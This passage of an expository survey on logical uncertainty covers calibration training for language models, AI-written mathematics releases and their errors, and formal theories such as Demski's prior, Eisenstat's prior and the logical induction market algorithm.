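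| Training | Accuracy in mathematics | Calibration error in mathematics | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a separate network to judge confidence | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The same, after practice on examples of reasoning about uncertainty | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

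(The third row is for a judging network trained on the log score.)

A model with 72.9% accuracy that always gave 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.27. The model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.26, so its stated confidence was barely better than constant certainty. The new reward removed most of this error with almost no loss of accuracy. The practice examples improved calibration further but reduced accuracy outside mathematics to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

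The separate judging network and the model trained with the new reward both had a calibration error of 0.10 in mathematics, but the judging network's confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it assigned more confidence to the correct answer about 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained with the new reward. The two forecasters who judged the ten odd numbers differed in the same way.

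Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, and that the uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing. Their method therefore trains a model to express a form of logical uncertainty. But the method needs an answer key, and the larger errors outside mathematics show that calibration can get worse on unfamiliar questions.

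They also checked whether the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to no more than 1, as consistency requires. For a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles, the totals were close to 1 on similar questions but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets. Training for calibration reduced the excess but didn't remove it, and the model could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

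### What a theorem prover's value estimate predicts

Theorem provers produce another number that people could mistake for a probability of truth. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Like AlphaGo, it combines a tree search with a neural network. The network gives each unfinished proof a value based on the goals that remain, and this value is roughly a forecast of how many more steps the program will need to finish.

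This forecast depends on the prover as well as the statement. A true theorem with a long proof can have a worse value than an easy theorem, and its value may improve as training makes the prover stronger. A very poor value can mean that the statement is false, that the axioms don't decide it, or that this prover is unlikely to find the proof.

Even a network that predicted the chance of finding a proof would not be predicting truth. If a prover with a fixed time limit proves 30% of a group of conjectures, refutes 20% and leaves the rest undecided, the right estimate of its chance of proving one of them is 30%. But as with programs that time out, any of the undecided conjectures could be true, so the share that are true could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

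The value estimate is still well suited to guiding a search. The search uses it to choose which branch to try next, and a bad estimate only wastes time because Lean rejects any faulty proof at the end. Without that final check, a mistaken judgment can end up in a published claim.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

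OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

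The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This share is not an estimate of the error rate, because one day was far too short for experts to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof.

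The withdrawals also show why anyone who assigns probabilities to such claims has to consider how they depend on each other. Suppose a reader gives each of the three proofs a 0.95 chance of being sound. If their errors were independent, all three would fail only once in 8,000 cases. But the other two proofs relied on the first, so the chance that all three fail is at least 0.05. (A failed proof does not show that its theorem is false, so the probability that the theorem is true may fall much less.)

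Experts can examine only a few manuscripts at a time. Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, his own field, and considered seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal verification. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. A full record of attempts would help outsiders estimate how often the model succeeds on each kind of problem. That estimate would be a sensible starting point for judging the model's next claim.

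Asking another model is a weak substitute for checking a result. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release of those results, and the answer called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". One OpenAI model's output therefore contradicted another's, but that alone doesn't show which was right.

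OpenAI had already misjudged a proof that February, when it submitted attempts at ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the formal statement, but people also need to know whether that statement matches the claim in ordinary language. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thought the Lean code probably contained a valid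 solution, so the mismatch cast more doubt on the written proof than on the result.

Later, in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes as a solution. If so, a reader could be almost certain that the formal theorem is true and still have little reason to believe the announcement.

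### Why consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong

A coherent predictor that is certain of the axioms is logically omniscient: it assigns probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. If a predictor is certain of the axioms but assigns any other probability to such a statement, its probabilities must be inconsistent. However, exposing the inconsistency may take an infeasible amount of computation.

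Good's axiom allows a predictor to assign lopsided probabilities to the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, such as 0.91 for a 7 and 0.01 for each other value. The predictor then gives 0.09 to "the digit is not a 7" and 0.95 to "the digit is odd". These probabilities are as consistent with each other as the ones that follow from giving each value 1/10. A challenger could force the predictor to the correct digit by going through the calculation line by line, but the calculation is far too long to carry out.

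People can test the same habit on digits they can compute. Each value appears about a tenth of the time there, so a predictor that always gave 7 a probability of 0.91 would have an average log penalty of about 4.15, compared with 2.30 for one that gave every value 1/10. That is good evidence against using 0.91 for the distant digit too, but none of the four checks requires a predictor to treat that digit like the computed ones.

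## What a formal theory is asked to provide, and which demands conflict

A theory needs a requirement beyond consistency to rule out a probability of 0.91 for that 7. One example is the rule that a reasoner's probability for a kind of statement should match how often such statements have turned out true. Researchers have proposed many such requirements, and some conflict with each other.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that a theory should come before the system that relies on it. In their view, testing a powerful AI system is not enough, and people also need to know exactly what problem it should solve and why it can be expected to solve it.

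Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of the game as a tree of moves showed what a perfect player would calculate. Nobody can search the whole tree, but people can judge a shortcut by how well it approximates that search. A definition of checkmate would not have given them that standard. The log score has a similar limitation, since it identifies a good forecaster once the answers are known but doesn't describe how to reason before then.

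A survey by Soares and Fallenstein, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concluded that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed yet. A reasoner who is unsure about a digit of pi must consider ten possibilities, nine of which are logically impossible. A theory therefore has to define these impossible possibilities and assign each an initial probability.

### The requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues collected twelve requirements from the literature. The first ten rows below cover all but two, which are more technical versions of learning patterns and of not ruling things out. The last three rows are goals that they say their theory does not or may not achieve.

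| Requirement | A reasoner that fails it |
|---|---|
| Computability | It gives every true statement 1 and every false one 0, which no program can do. |
| Coherence in the limit | However long it thinks, it gives a conjecture and its negation 0.6 each. |
| Approximate coherence before proof | It gives every statement 0 until it finds a proof, so an open conjecture and its negation both get 0. |
| Learning patterns | It computes a million digits of pi, finds that about a tenth are 7s, and gives the next digit a 1/2 chance of being a 7. |
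| Calibration | Only half of the statements it puts at 0.9 are true. |
| Not ruling out what the axioms can't refute | It gives probability 0 to the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. |
| Conditional probabilities | It has no answer to how likely one conjecture is if another is true. |
| Self-knowledge | It gives a statement 0.9 but is sure that it gives it less than 0.5. |
| Self-trust | It expects more thought to make its answers worse. |
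| Inexploitability | A simple betting program can win money from it for ever. |
| Efficiency | It takes longer to estimate a digit than to compute it. |
| Usefulness for decisions | It can't tell which calculation is most worth doing next. |
| Reasoning from false statements | It accepts both "if I moved my queen, I would win" and "if I moved my queen, I would lose". |

Several of these demands are old. Good proposed a form of approximate coherence in 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted reasoners not to rule out claims that haven't been refuted, and Jaakko Hintikka proposed self-knowledge. Logical induction, the theory of Garrabrant and colleagues, imposes only computability and inexploitability, and the other ten demands follow as theorems.

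Making decisions takes more than good probabilities. Suppose a chess program compares moves by working out what would happen if it made each one, and it can prove from its own code that it won't move its queen. Then "I move my queen" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so the program can prove both that the move would win and that it would lose. It needs another way to work out what would happen if a false statement were true. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such cases.

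A trained network can meet the requirements to be computable and efficient, to learn patterns, and to be calibrated on familiar statements. Training doesn't guarantee that it will meet the requirements that concern logical relations or its own beliefs.

### Drawing a complete theory at random

By Gaifman's 1964 theorem, any way of drawing a model at random gives coherent probabilities, so the theorem does not determine which one to use. Drawing a model amounts to drawing a complete theory, a consistent set of sentences that settles whether each sentence is true or false.

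Marcus Hutter and colleagues, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), looked for distributions that could learn general laws from examples, and they used a richer language called higher-order logic. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), proposed a simple random process. Applied to arithmetic, it works like this:

1. Start with the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
2. Draw a sentence at random. Every sentence has some chance, and short ones have more.
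3. Add the sentence if it is consistent with everything in the theory so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat for ever.

Every sentence is eventually drawn, so the theory ends up complete. Any sentence that the axioms can't refute has a nonzero chance of being included, because it might be drawn first.

No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to appear. But Demski showed that a program can approximate the resulting probabilities. For example, it can keep each sentence until it finds a contradiction, then remove that sentence and redo all later choices.

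This prior learns poorly from frequencies. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* gives the example of a property Q that holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10<sup>100</sup>. Someone who knows this should give Q(n) a probability of 0.9 when n is an arbitrary number in that range picked out by a short formula, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. This is probably because "Q(n)" and its negation are both short sentences with similar chances of being drawn. The process will often draw one of them before anything else that bears on n, and either is consistent with the 90% figure.

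*A basis for pattern-matching in logical uncertainty* describes the same failure in a dialogue with a robot. The robot is told that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are "odd" but not what the word means. It treats every way of labelling the numbers as equally likely, so it gives 9 a 50% probability of being "odd". If it also learns that a 14-character rule defines the word, it favours simple patterns and raises the probability to 65.1%. This preference lets the robot learn from examples, but it can still learn the wrong rule. In the dialogue "odd" secretly means prime, so 9 is not "odd".

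Before they developed logical induction, MIRI's researchers had one method that respected logical relations it had not yet proved and another that learned from frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that they found it difficult to do both with one method.

### Why no program can be coherent and certain of the axioms

Demski's process needs approximation because of a general obstacle. Suppose a program computes coherent probabilities and assigns probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic. It then assigns 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. Someone could use it to build a sorter that computes a sentence's probability to within 0.1 and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The sorter would always stop, and it would answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Its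 answers to other sentences would not matter.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such sorter can exist. We can write a sentence D, using Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference, which states that the sorter outputs "no" for D.

- If the sorter answers "no", D is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by going through the sorter's calculation step by step, so the sorter has answered "no" to a provable sentence.
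- If the sorter answers "yes", D is false. Peano arithmetic can refute it in the same way, so the sorter has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence.

The argument also applies to neural networks, whether or not their probabilities are coherent. A network that accepts sentences of any length is a program that always stops, so it can't put every provable sentence above 0.5 and every refutable one below. However long its training, it must get infinitely many sentences wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would produce a program that makes none, which is impossible. This is a weak limit in practice, since the mistakes might all be on sentences nobody will ever ask about.

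### Why the Gaifman condition demands too much

The four checks in Christiano's training game allow a predictor to give every case of Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1 and the conjecture itself 0.01. The Gaifman condition forbids this by requiring the probability of "for all n, F(n)" to equal the limit, as k grows, of the probability that F holds for the first k numbers. If every finite run of cases has probability 1, the general claim must have probability 1 too.

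The Gaifman condition also lets evidence confirm general laws about the physical world. Suppose a law starts with a probability of 0.01. After n successful tests, its probability is 0.01 divided by the prior probability that all n tests would succeed. Under the condition, this divisor falls towards 0.01 as n grows, so the probability of the law rises towards 1. Without the condition, the divisor could level off at 0.5, and the probability of the law would never exceed 0.02 however many tests it passed.

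In arithmetic, though, the condition leaves no room for doubt about anything. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that if coherent probabilities give the axioms of Peano arithmetic 1 and satisfy the Gaifman condition, they give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof goes from simple sentences to complex ones:

1. A finite calculation settles a sentence such as "1,009 is prime". Peano arithmetic can prove or refute it, so its probability is already 1 or 0.
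2. Goldbach's conjecture makes a claim about every even number, and a calculation can check each case. If it is true, every finite run of cases has probability 1, so the condition gives the conjecture 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can prove that some number is a counterexample, so the conjecture gets 0.
3. The twin prime conjecture states that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. For any particular n, the denial of "there is a pair above n" is a claim of the same form as Goldbach's, so step 2 has already given it the correct value of 1 or 0. The Gaifman condition then fixes the conjecture in the same way.
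4. Every sentence of arithmetic has an equivalent form with finitely many alternations of "for all" and "there is", so repeating the argument covers them all.

A reasoner of this kind would be certain even about questions that the axioms leave open. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the reasoner assigns probability 1 to its consistency. This conflicts with the requirement not to rule out claims that the axioms can't refute, because the axioms can't refute the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

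No program can even approach these probabilities in the limit. A program computes a value in the limit if its guesses eventually settle towards the right one, even if nobody can tell when. For example, it can compute whether another program halts in this way by running that program, guessing "no", and switching to "yes" if it stops. If a program could do the same for the truth of every sentence of arithmetic, then "the guesses for this sentence eventually stay above 1/2" could be written as a formula of arithmetic that holds for exactly the true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. If one did, there would be a sentence stating that the formula does not hold for that same sentence, and it would be true exactly if it were false.

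### Which hopes the 2026 theorems close

Mercier and colleagues present their results as limits on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's project. He wanted a logic of induction whose language was rich enough for all of empirical science and whose probabilities a learning machine could use. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir built a system with a rich language. They interpreted arithmetic as describing the ordinary whole numbers, gave every arithmetical truth probability 1, and left only empirical statements uncertain, such as "the fiftieth swan is white".

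Gaifman and Snir knew that no formula of arithmetic could define the full set of probabilities, so they asked only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable, since these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain almost no arithmetic, so the approach loses the rich language that motivated the project.

Mercier and colleagues prove that dropping the Gaifman condition and keeping the rest of the system changes nothing as long as every model contains the same objects and the language has a name for each one. In such models, "for all n, F(n)" holds exactly when F holds for every named object, so the Gaifman condition follows from the other rules. Avoiding the condition requires allowing models with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

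If those models are allowed, a program can compute coherent probabilities in the limit. Mercier and colleagues construct such probabilities by going through all sentences in a fixed order and adding each one to a theory unless the theory so far refutes it. The resulting theory gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so evidence can never change these probabilities. Mercier and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of several such theories, each built on different empirical claims.

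These averages can learn from evidence, but they give probability 0 to some sentences that the axioms can't refute. For any m complete theories, there are m + 1 mutually exclusive sentences that Peano arithmetic doesn't refute. Each theory makes at most one of them true, so at least one has probability 0 in the average. Demski's random process avoids this problem, and a program can approximate it too, so it is the better example of what remains possible.

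A program whose guesses only ever rise towards the right probability would also be useful, because a guess of 0.3 would guarantee that the probability was at least 0.3. Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent probabilities that give the axioms probability 1 can be approached in this way, from below or from above. Since P(A) = 1 − P(not-A), a rising lower bound on P(not-A) gives a falling upper bound on P(A). Someone could therefore compute P(A) to any desired accuracy by running the program on A and not-A until the two bounds on P(A) were close enough together. The argument about the sorter shows that this is impossible.

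Only computation in the limit is left, which Mercier and colleagues consider almost useless because at any finite stage nobody knows how far the current guess is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know something about how fast a method converges. The paper does not discuss logical induction, but part of the complaint applies to it too, since Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor.

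The theorems don't rule out a reasoner that is uncertain about some consequences of its axioms. Mercier and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may contradict each other. They also suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B. This is close to the condition Garber placed on his entailment sentences.

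### Changing a belief by choosing which proofs to show

A reasoner can be uncertain about unproved theorems and still follow Bayes' rule. It can start with probabilities that respect only "and", "or" and "not", a condition that a program can check with truth tables, and update whenever it sees a proof. If it initially gives every theorem a positive probability, it seems reasonable to expect its beliefs to approach coherence as it sees more theorems.

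In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that a person who chooses the order of the proofs can prevent this. The simplest version of the argument, credited mainly to Garrabrant, starts with a statement A that the reasoner is unsure about. There must be a theorem B whose probability given A, according to the reasoner, is 1/2 or less. Otherwise the reasoner's probabilities given A would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. (If the reasoner computes probabilities only approximately, any number slightly above 1/2 works instead.) Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is also a theorem, and the person shows the reasoner a proof of it.

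A proof that A implies B lowers the probability of A. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5 and B has a probability of 0.4 given A. Then "A and B" has a probability of 0.2, "A and not-B" has 0.3, and not-A has 0.5. The proof eliminates "A and not-B", so the new probability of A is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Demski compares this to losing confidence in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

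In general, the proof multiplies the odds on A by the probability of B given A, so it at least halves them. If each proof exactly halves the odds, ten proofs bring a probability of 0.5 below 0.001. The person can then show proofs of the form "not-A implies B", choosing each B to be unlikely given not-A. Each of these doubles the odds on A, and twenty of them bring its probability above 0.999, even though every proof is correct and none of them settles whether A is true.

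If the axioms don't decide A, this can go on forever. But it also works on statements that someone will eventually settle, so the reasoner could be almost certain of a false statement until its refutation appears. Demski was less concerned about malicious teachers than about reasoners that mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next. He also showed that a reasoner has a similar problem if it updates on the fact that B is provable instead of on B itself.

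The same reasoning shows that the total log penalty has no upper limit. After any series of proofs, the reasoner still gives some other theorem a probability of 1/2 or less. A person who keeps choosing such theorems adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total each time.

One reader pointed out that a theorem prover could show a matching proof about not-A after each proof about A, which would keep the probability within a certain range. Someone at MIRI suggested that the real mistake is to ignore how the proofs were selected. A person who sees ten red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random or looked for red ones. Demski had not found a good way to make the reasoner account for this selection.

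### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat later found a prior, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, that limits how far selected proofs can move a belief. The prior uses Demski's random process with two changes. First, the process discards a sentence only if truth tables show that it contradicts the sentences already drawn, which a program can check in finite time. Second, the reasoner treats the order of the draws as the order in which it will see proofs. If the tenth proof it sees is of a sentence S, it updates on "the tenth sentence drawn is S" instead of just on S.

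Let μ(A) be the chance that a single draw from the original distribution produces A. As long as the sentences seen so far don't settle A by truth tables, the next draw has a chance of at least μ(A) of being A and at least μ(not-A) of being not-A. The probability of A therefore stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not-A), however many unwelcome implications the reasoner has seen.

Eisenstat's prior also converges. For any sentence A, some finite set of sentences is so large that the process will almost certainly draw A or not-A before it draws anything outside the set. For example, if each draw has a 0.001 chance of producing A and a 0.00001 chance of producing a sentence outside the set, A will come up before an outside sentence about 99% of the time, unless something in the set settles A first. Because the set is finite, the reasoner eventually has seen every logical relation between its members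 that it will ever see. After that, a proof that connects A to a sentence outside the set hardly changes the probability of A.

The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its probabilities become coherent in the limit, and each theorem gets probability 1. This does not contradict the argument about the sorter, because at every finite stage the reasoner is still unsure about theorems it hasn't seen.

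The protection is weak for most statements. As a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out, the values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a value above 0.01. For all but a finite number of statements, the lower limit is so close to 0 and the upper limit so close to 1 that someone who selects the proofs could still move the probability from about 0.01 to about 0.99 and back. The reasoner also never notices the selection, and even after a thousand one-sided proofs it expects the next sentence to be an ordinary random draw.

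A follow-up, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to extend Eisenstat's idea to a process that draws programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, so the prior can give positive probability to some infinite patterns. Demski still considered logical induction the best theory available. Its probabilities also converge regardless of the order of the proofs, but its updates are not exactly Bayesian.

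## A market in mathematical statements: logical induction

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone can bet against it. Its standard, which is weaker than coherence, is that no fast betting program should be able to win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines this standard precisely and gives an algorithm that meets it.

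### How the market works

Each day the market gives every sentence of a formal language a price from 0 to 1, which is also the sentence's probability. If the price is 0.75, traders can buy or sell shares in the sentence for 75 cents each. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Some program must be able to compute all the prices.

Meanwhile, a deductive process lists more and more proved statements. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The prices are meant to be forecasts of which statements the process will list.

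Many sentences never appear on the list, and neither do their negations, so the definition uses worlds to value shares in them. A world makes every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Until the process settles a digit of pi, the digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others, although one of these cases is logically impossible. This gives a definite meaning to the impossible possibilities that Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory would need.

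A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day. It can use all prices so far, including that day's, but it must work out its strategy for day n in time bounded by a fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in its negation costs 5 cents and a share in Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three in its negation and one in Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Before the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2", the trader loses $6.47 in the worst plausible world. Afterwards, it gains $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false, so it makes a profit in every plausible world.

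A trader exploits the market if the values of its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor for a given deductive process if no trader that keeps to the time limit exploits it.

Because the definition uses plausible worlds, a trader can profit even if the process never proves any sentence the trader bought. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process lists "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

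### A bet on the digits of pi

The sentences "the 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of pi is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are quick to write down but increasingly slow to check. If the market prices the nth sentence at 0.06 on day n, but a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader that buys 1,000 of these shares pays $60 and can expect to collect about $100.

The trader can't simply buy a share every day, though. Checking takes longer and longer, so unsettled shares would pile up, and in some plausible world all of them are worthless. A million unsettled shares would mean a possible loss of $60,000, and that possible loss would grow with every share added. A trader with unlimited possible losses doesn't count as exploiting the market.

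The trader can avoid this by buying one share and waiting until it can confirm that digit before buying another, so it never has more than 6 cents at stake on an unsettled digit. A run of 50 digits without a 7 would still lose it $3. But if the fraction of 7s among its purchases tends to a tenth, its average gain tends to 4 cents a share. Its total gain then grows without limit while its worst loss along the way is finite, so the trader exploits the market.

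To make its orders continuous, the trader can buy a full share when the price is 0.07 or less, nothing when it is 0.08 or more, and a fraction in between, such as half a share at 0.075. In a logical inductor this trader must fail, so the price of the nth sentence on day n is 0.07 or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any threshold below 0.1, and a trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high. The price therefore tends to 0.1.

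This argument assumes that no fast rule can pick out digits that are unusually likely or unlikely to be 7s. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of provable or refutable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence that a fast program can select. The program may use the prices to make its selection. They proved that if a fast program can write out such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense. If someone found a fast way to predict them, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to follow the better predictions.

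A stronger version of the theorem covers sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in a block has the same answer. These resemble the repeated coin predictions that made total scores misleading when answers arrived late. If nobody can predict the blocks, the price still tends to 0.5, even though the overall fraction of true sentences keeps swinging.

The calibration theorem is, roughly, that if the market gives infinitely many sentences in a sequence a price near 0.8, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, then it converges to about 0.8. If the fraction does not converge, it still returns to about 0.8 infinitely often. The theorem allows for a block of a billion true sentences, after which a reasoner that gave each of them 0.5 looks badly calibrated, although it could not have done better.

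### Why any finite stretch of prices can be wrong

These theorems rule out giving every distant digit a probability of 0.91 of being a 7. A trader could sell shares at 91 cents and pay out $1 only one time in ten, for an average gain of 81 cents per share. The trader's gains would be unlimited only if this pricing continued forever, so the criterion does not rule out a price of 0.91 for any particular digit on any particular day.

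Changing a logical inductor's prices to arbitrary numbers on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day, but the prices could also be arbitrary for the first 10<sup>100</sup> days. No record of prices that people could ever collect would therefore show whether a market meets the criterion. Calculating a log score on settled statements is a much less ambitious test, but developers can do it today.

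### How the algorithm sets prices

The proof that logical inductors exist is an algorithm for constructing one. It works as follows:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and it stops any program that runs over its limit. Every fast trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader number k joins the market on day k.
2. **Limit their losses.** For each trader, the algorithm makes copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's order whenever that order could take its losses beyond its budget in some plausible world.
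3. **Combine their orders.** The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2<sup>k+b</sup>. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. **Set the prices.** On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the combined order can gain at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars in any world.

The last step allows gains of at most $1/2, $1/4, $1/8 and so on, so the combined order never gains more than $1 in total. Suppose some trader exploited the market. Its possible losses would be limited, so a copy with a large enough budget could place all the same orders and make unlimited gains. The combined order would receive a fixed fraction of those gains, and the other copies could lose at most $2, so the combined order would also make unlimited gains. But it never gains more than $1, so no such trader exists.

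Finding the prices is the hard part, because the orders depend on them. Suppose only two traders trade shares in a sentence. At a price of p, the first orders 0.6 − p shares and has a weight of 1/4, while the second orders 0.3 − p shares and has a weight of 1/8. A negative order is a sale. The weighted sum of their orders is 0.1875 − 0.375p, which is zero when p = 0.5. At that price the first trader buys 0.1 of a share and the second sells 0.2, and these orders cancel once they are weighted.

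With many sentences, the orders can depend on all the prices at once. Suppose a continuous rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined order would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, without going above 1 or below 0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order for each sentence is zero, a purchase at $1 or a sale at $0, and none of these can make money in any world. A program can't always find these prices exactly, but it can search through fractions until it finds prices close enough.

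A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, because otherwise there may be no price that balances them. For example, a sentence can state that its own price today is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would place an order at every price, so no price would balance its orders. If its orders vary continuously, they must be zero at some price between buying and selling.

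The budgets let the market learn from experience. A trader's profits increase the amount it can afford to lose, so it can place larger orders and move prices further. A trader that keeps losing has to place smaller orders.

### The cost of running it

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To test a single set of prices, it searches through every way of assigning true or false to the sentences in the combined order. For 100 sentences, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends heavily on how the program lists the traders and the fractions. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

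Oscar Cunningham points out a more basic limitation in a comment on Yuan's post about the paper. The trader that combines all the fast traders isn't itself fast, and the algorithm has to calculate what this combined trader will do. The algorithm therefore protects a slow reasoner from faster bettors, but it doesn't describe what a reasoner should believe if it has only as much time as the bettors.

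Garrabrant and colleagues point out that polynomial time is not essential to the definition. One could restrict traders to strategies that take time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>, for example. The market's prices would then be easier to compute, but the definition would rule out fewer kinds of mistake.

### Why the prices settle down

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence tends to a limit. Suppose the price of the twin prime conjecture fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy as the price fell from 0.45 to 0.4 and sell as it rose from 0.55 to 0.6, holding at most one share at a time. It would gain at least 10 cents in each full cycle and never risk more than 50 cents. Its total gain would grow without bound, so it would exploit the market, which the criterion forbids. The same argument works for any two levels, so the price can't keep swinging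 between them.

Without the cap of one share, a trader could buy 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next, 1,000 in the one after, and so on. It would still profit each time, but it would risk more with each purchase, so its possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the market.

The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of a provable sentence approaches 1, the price of a refutable one approaches 0, and the limits satisfy the other laws of probability. If the price of a proved sentence levelled off at 0.95, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time without risk.

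Before the limit, the prices can be badly incoherent. In one of the paper's examples, "A and B" has a price of 0.12 on day 17, while B alone has a price of 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second would make the probability of A given B equal to 12, so the paper's definition of conditional probability caps the result at 1.

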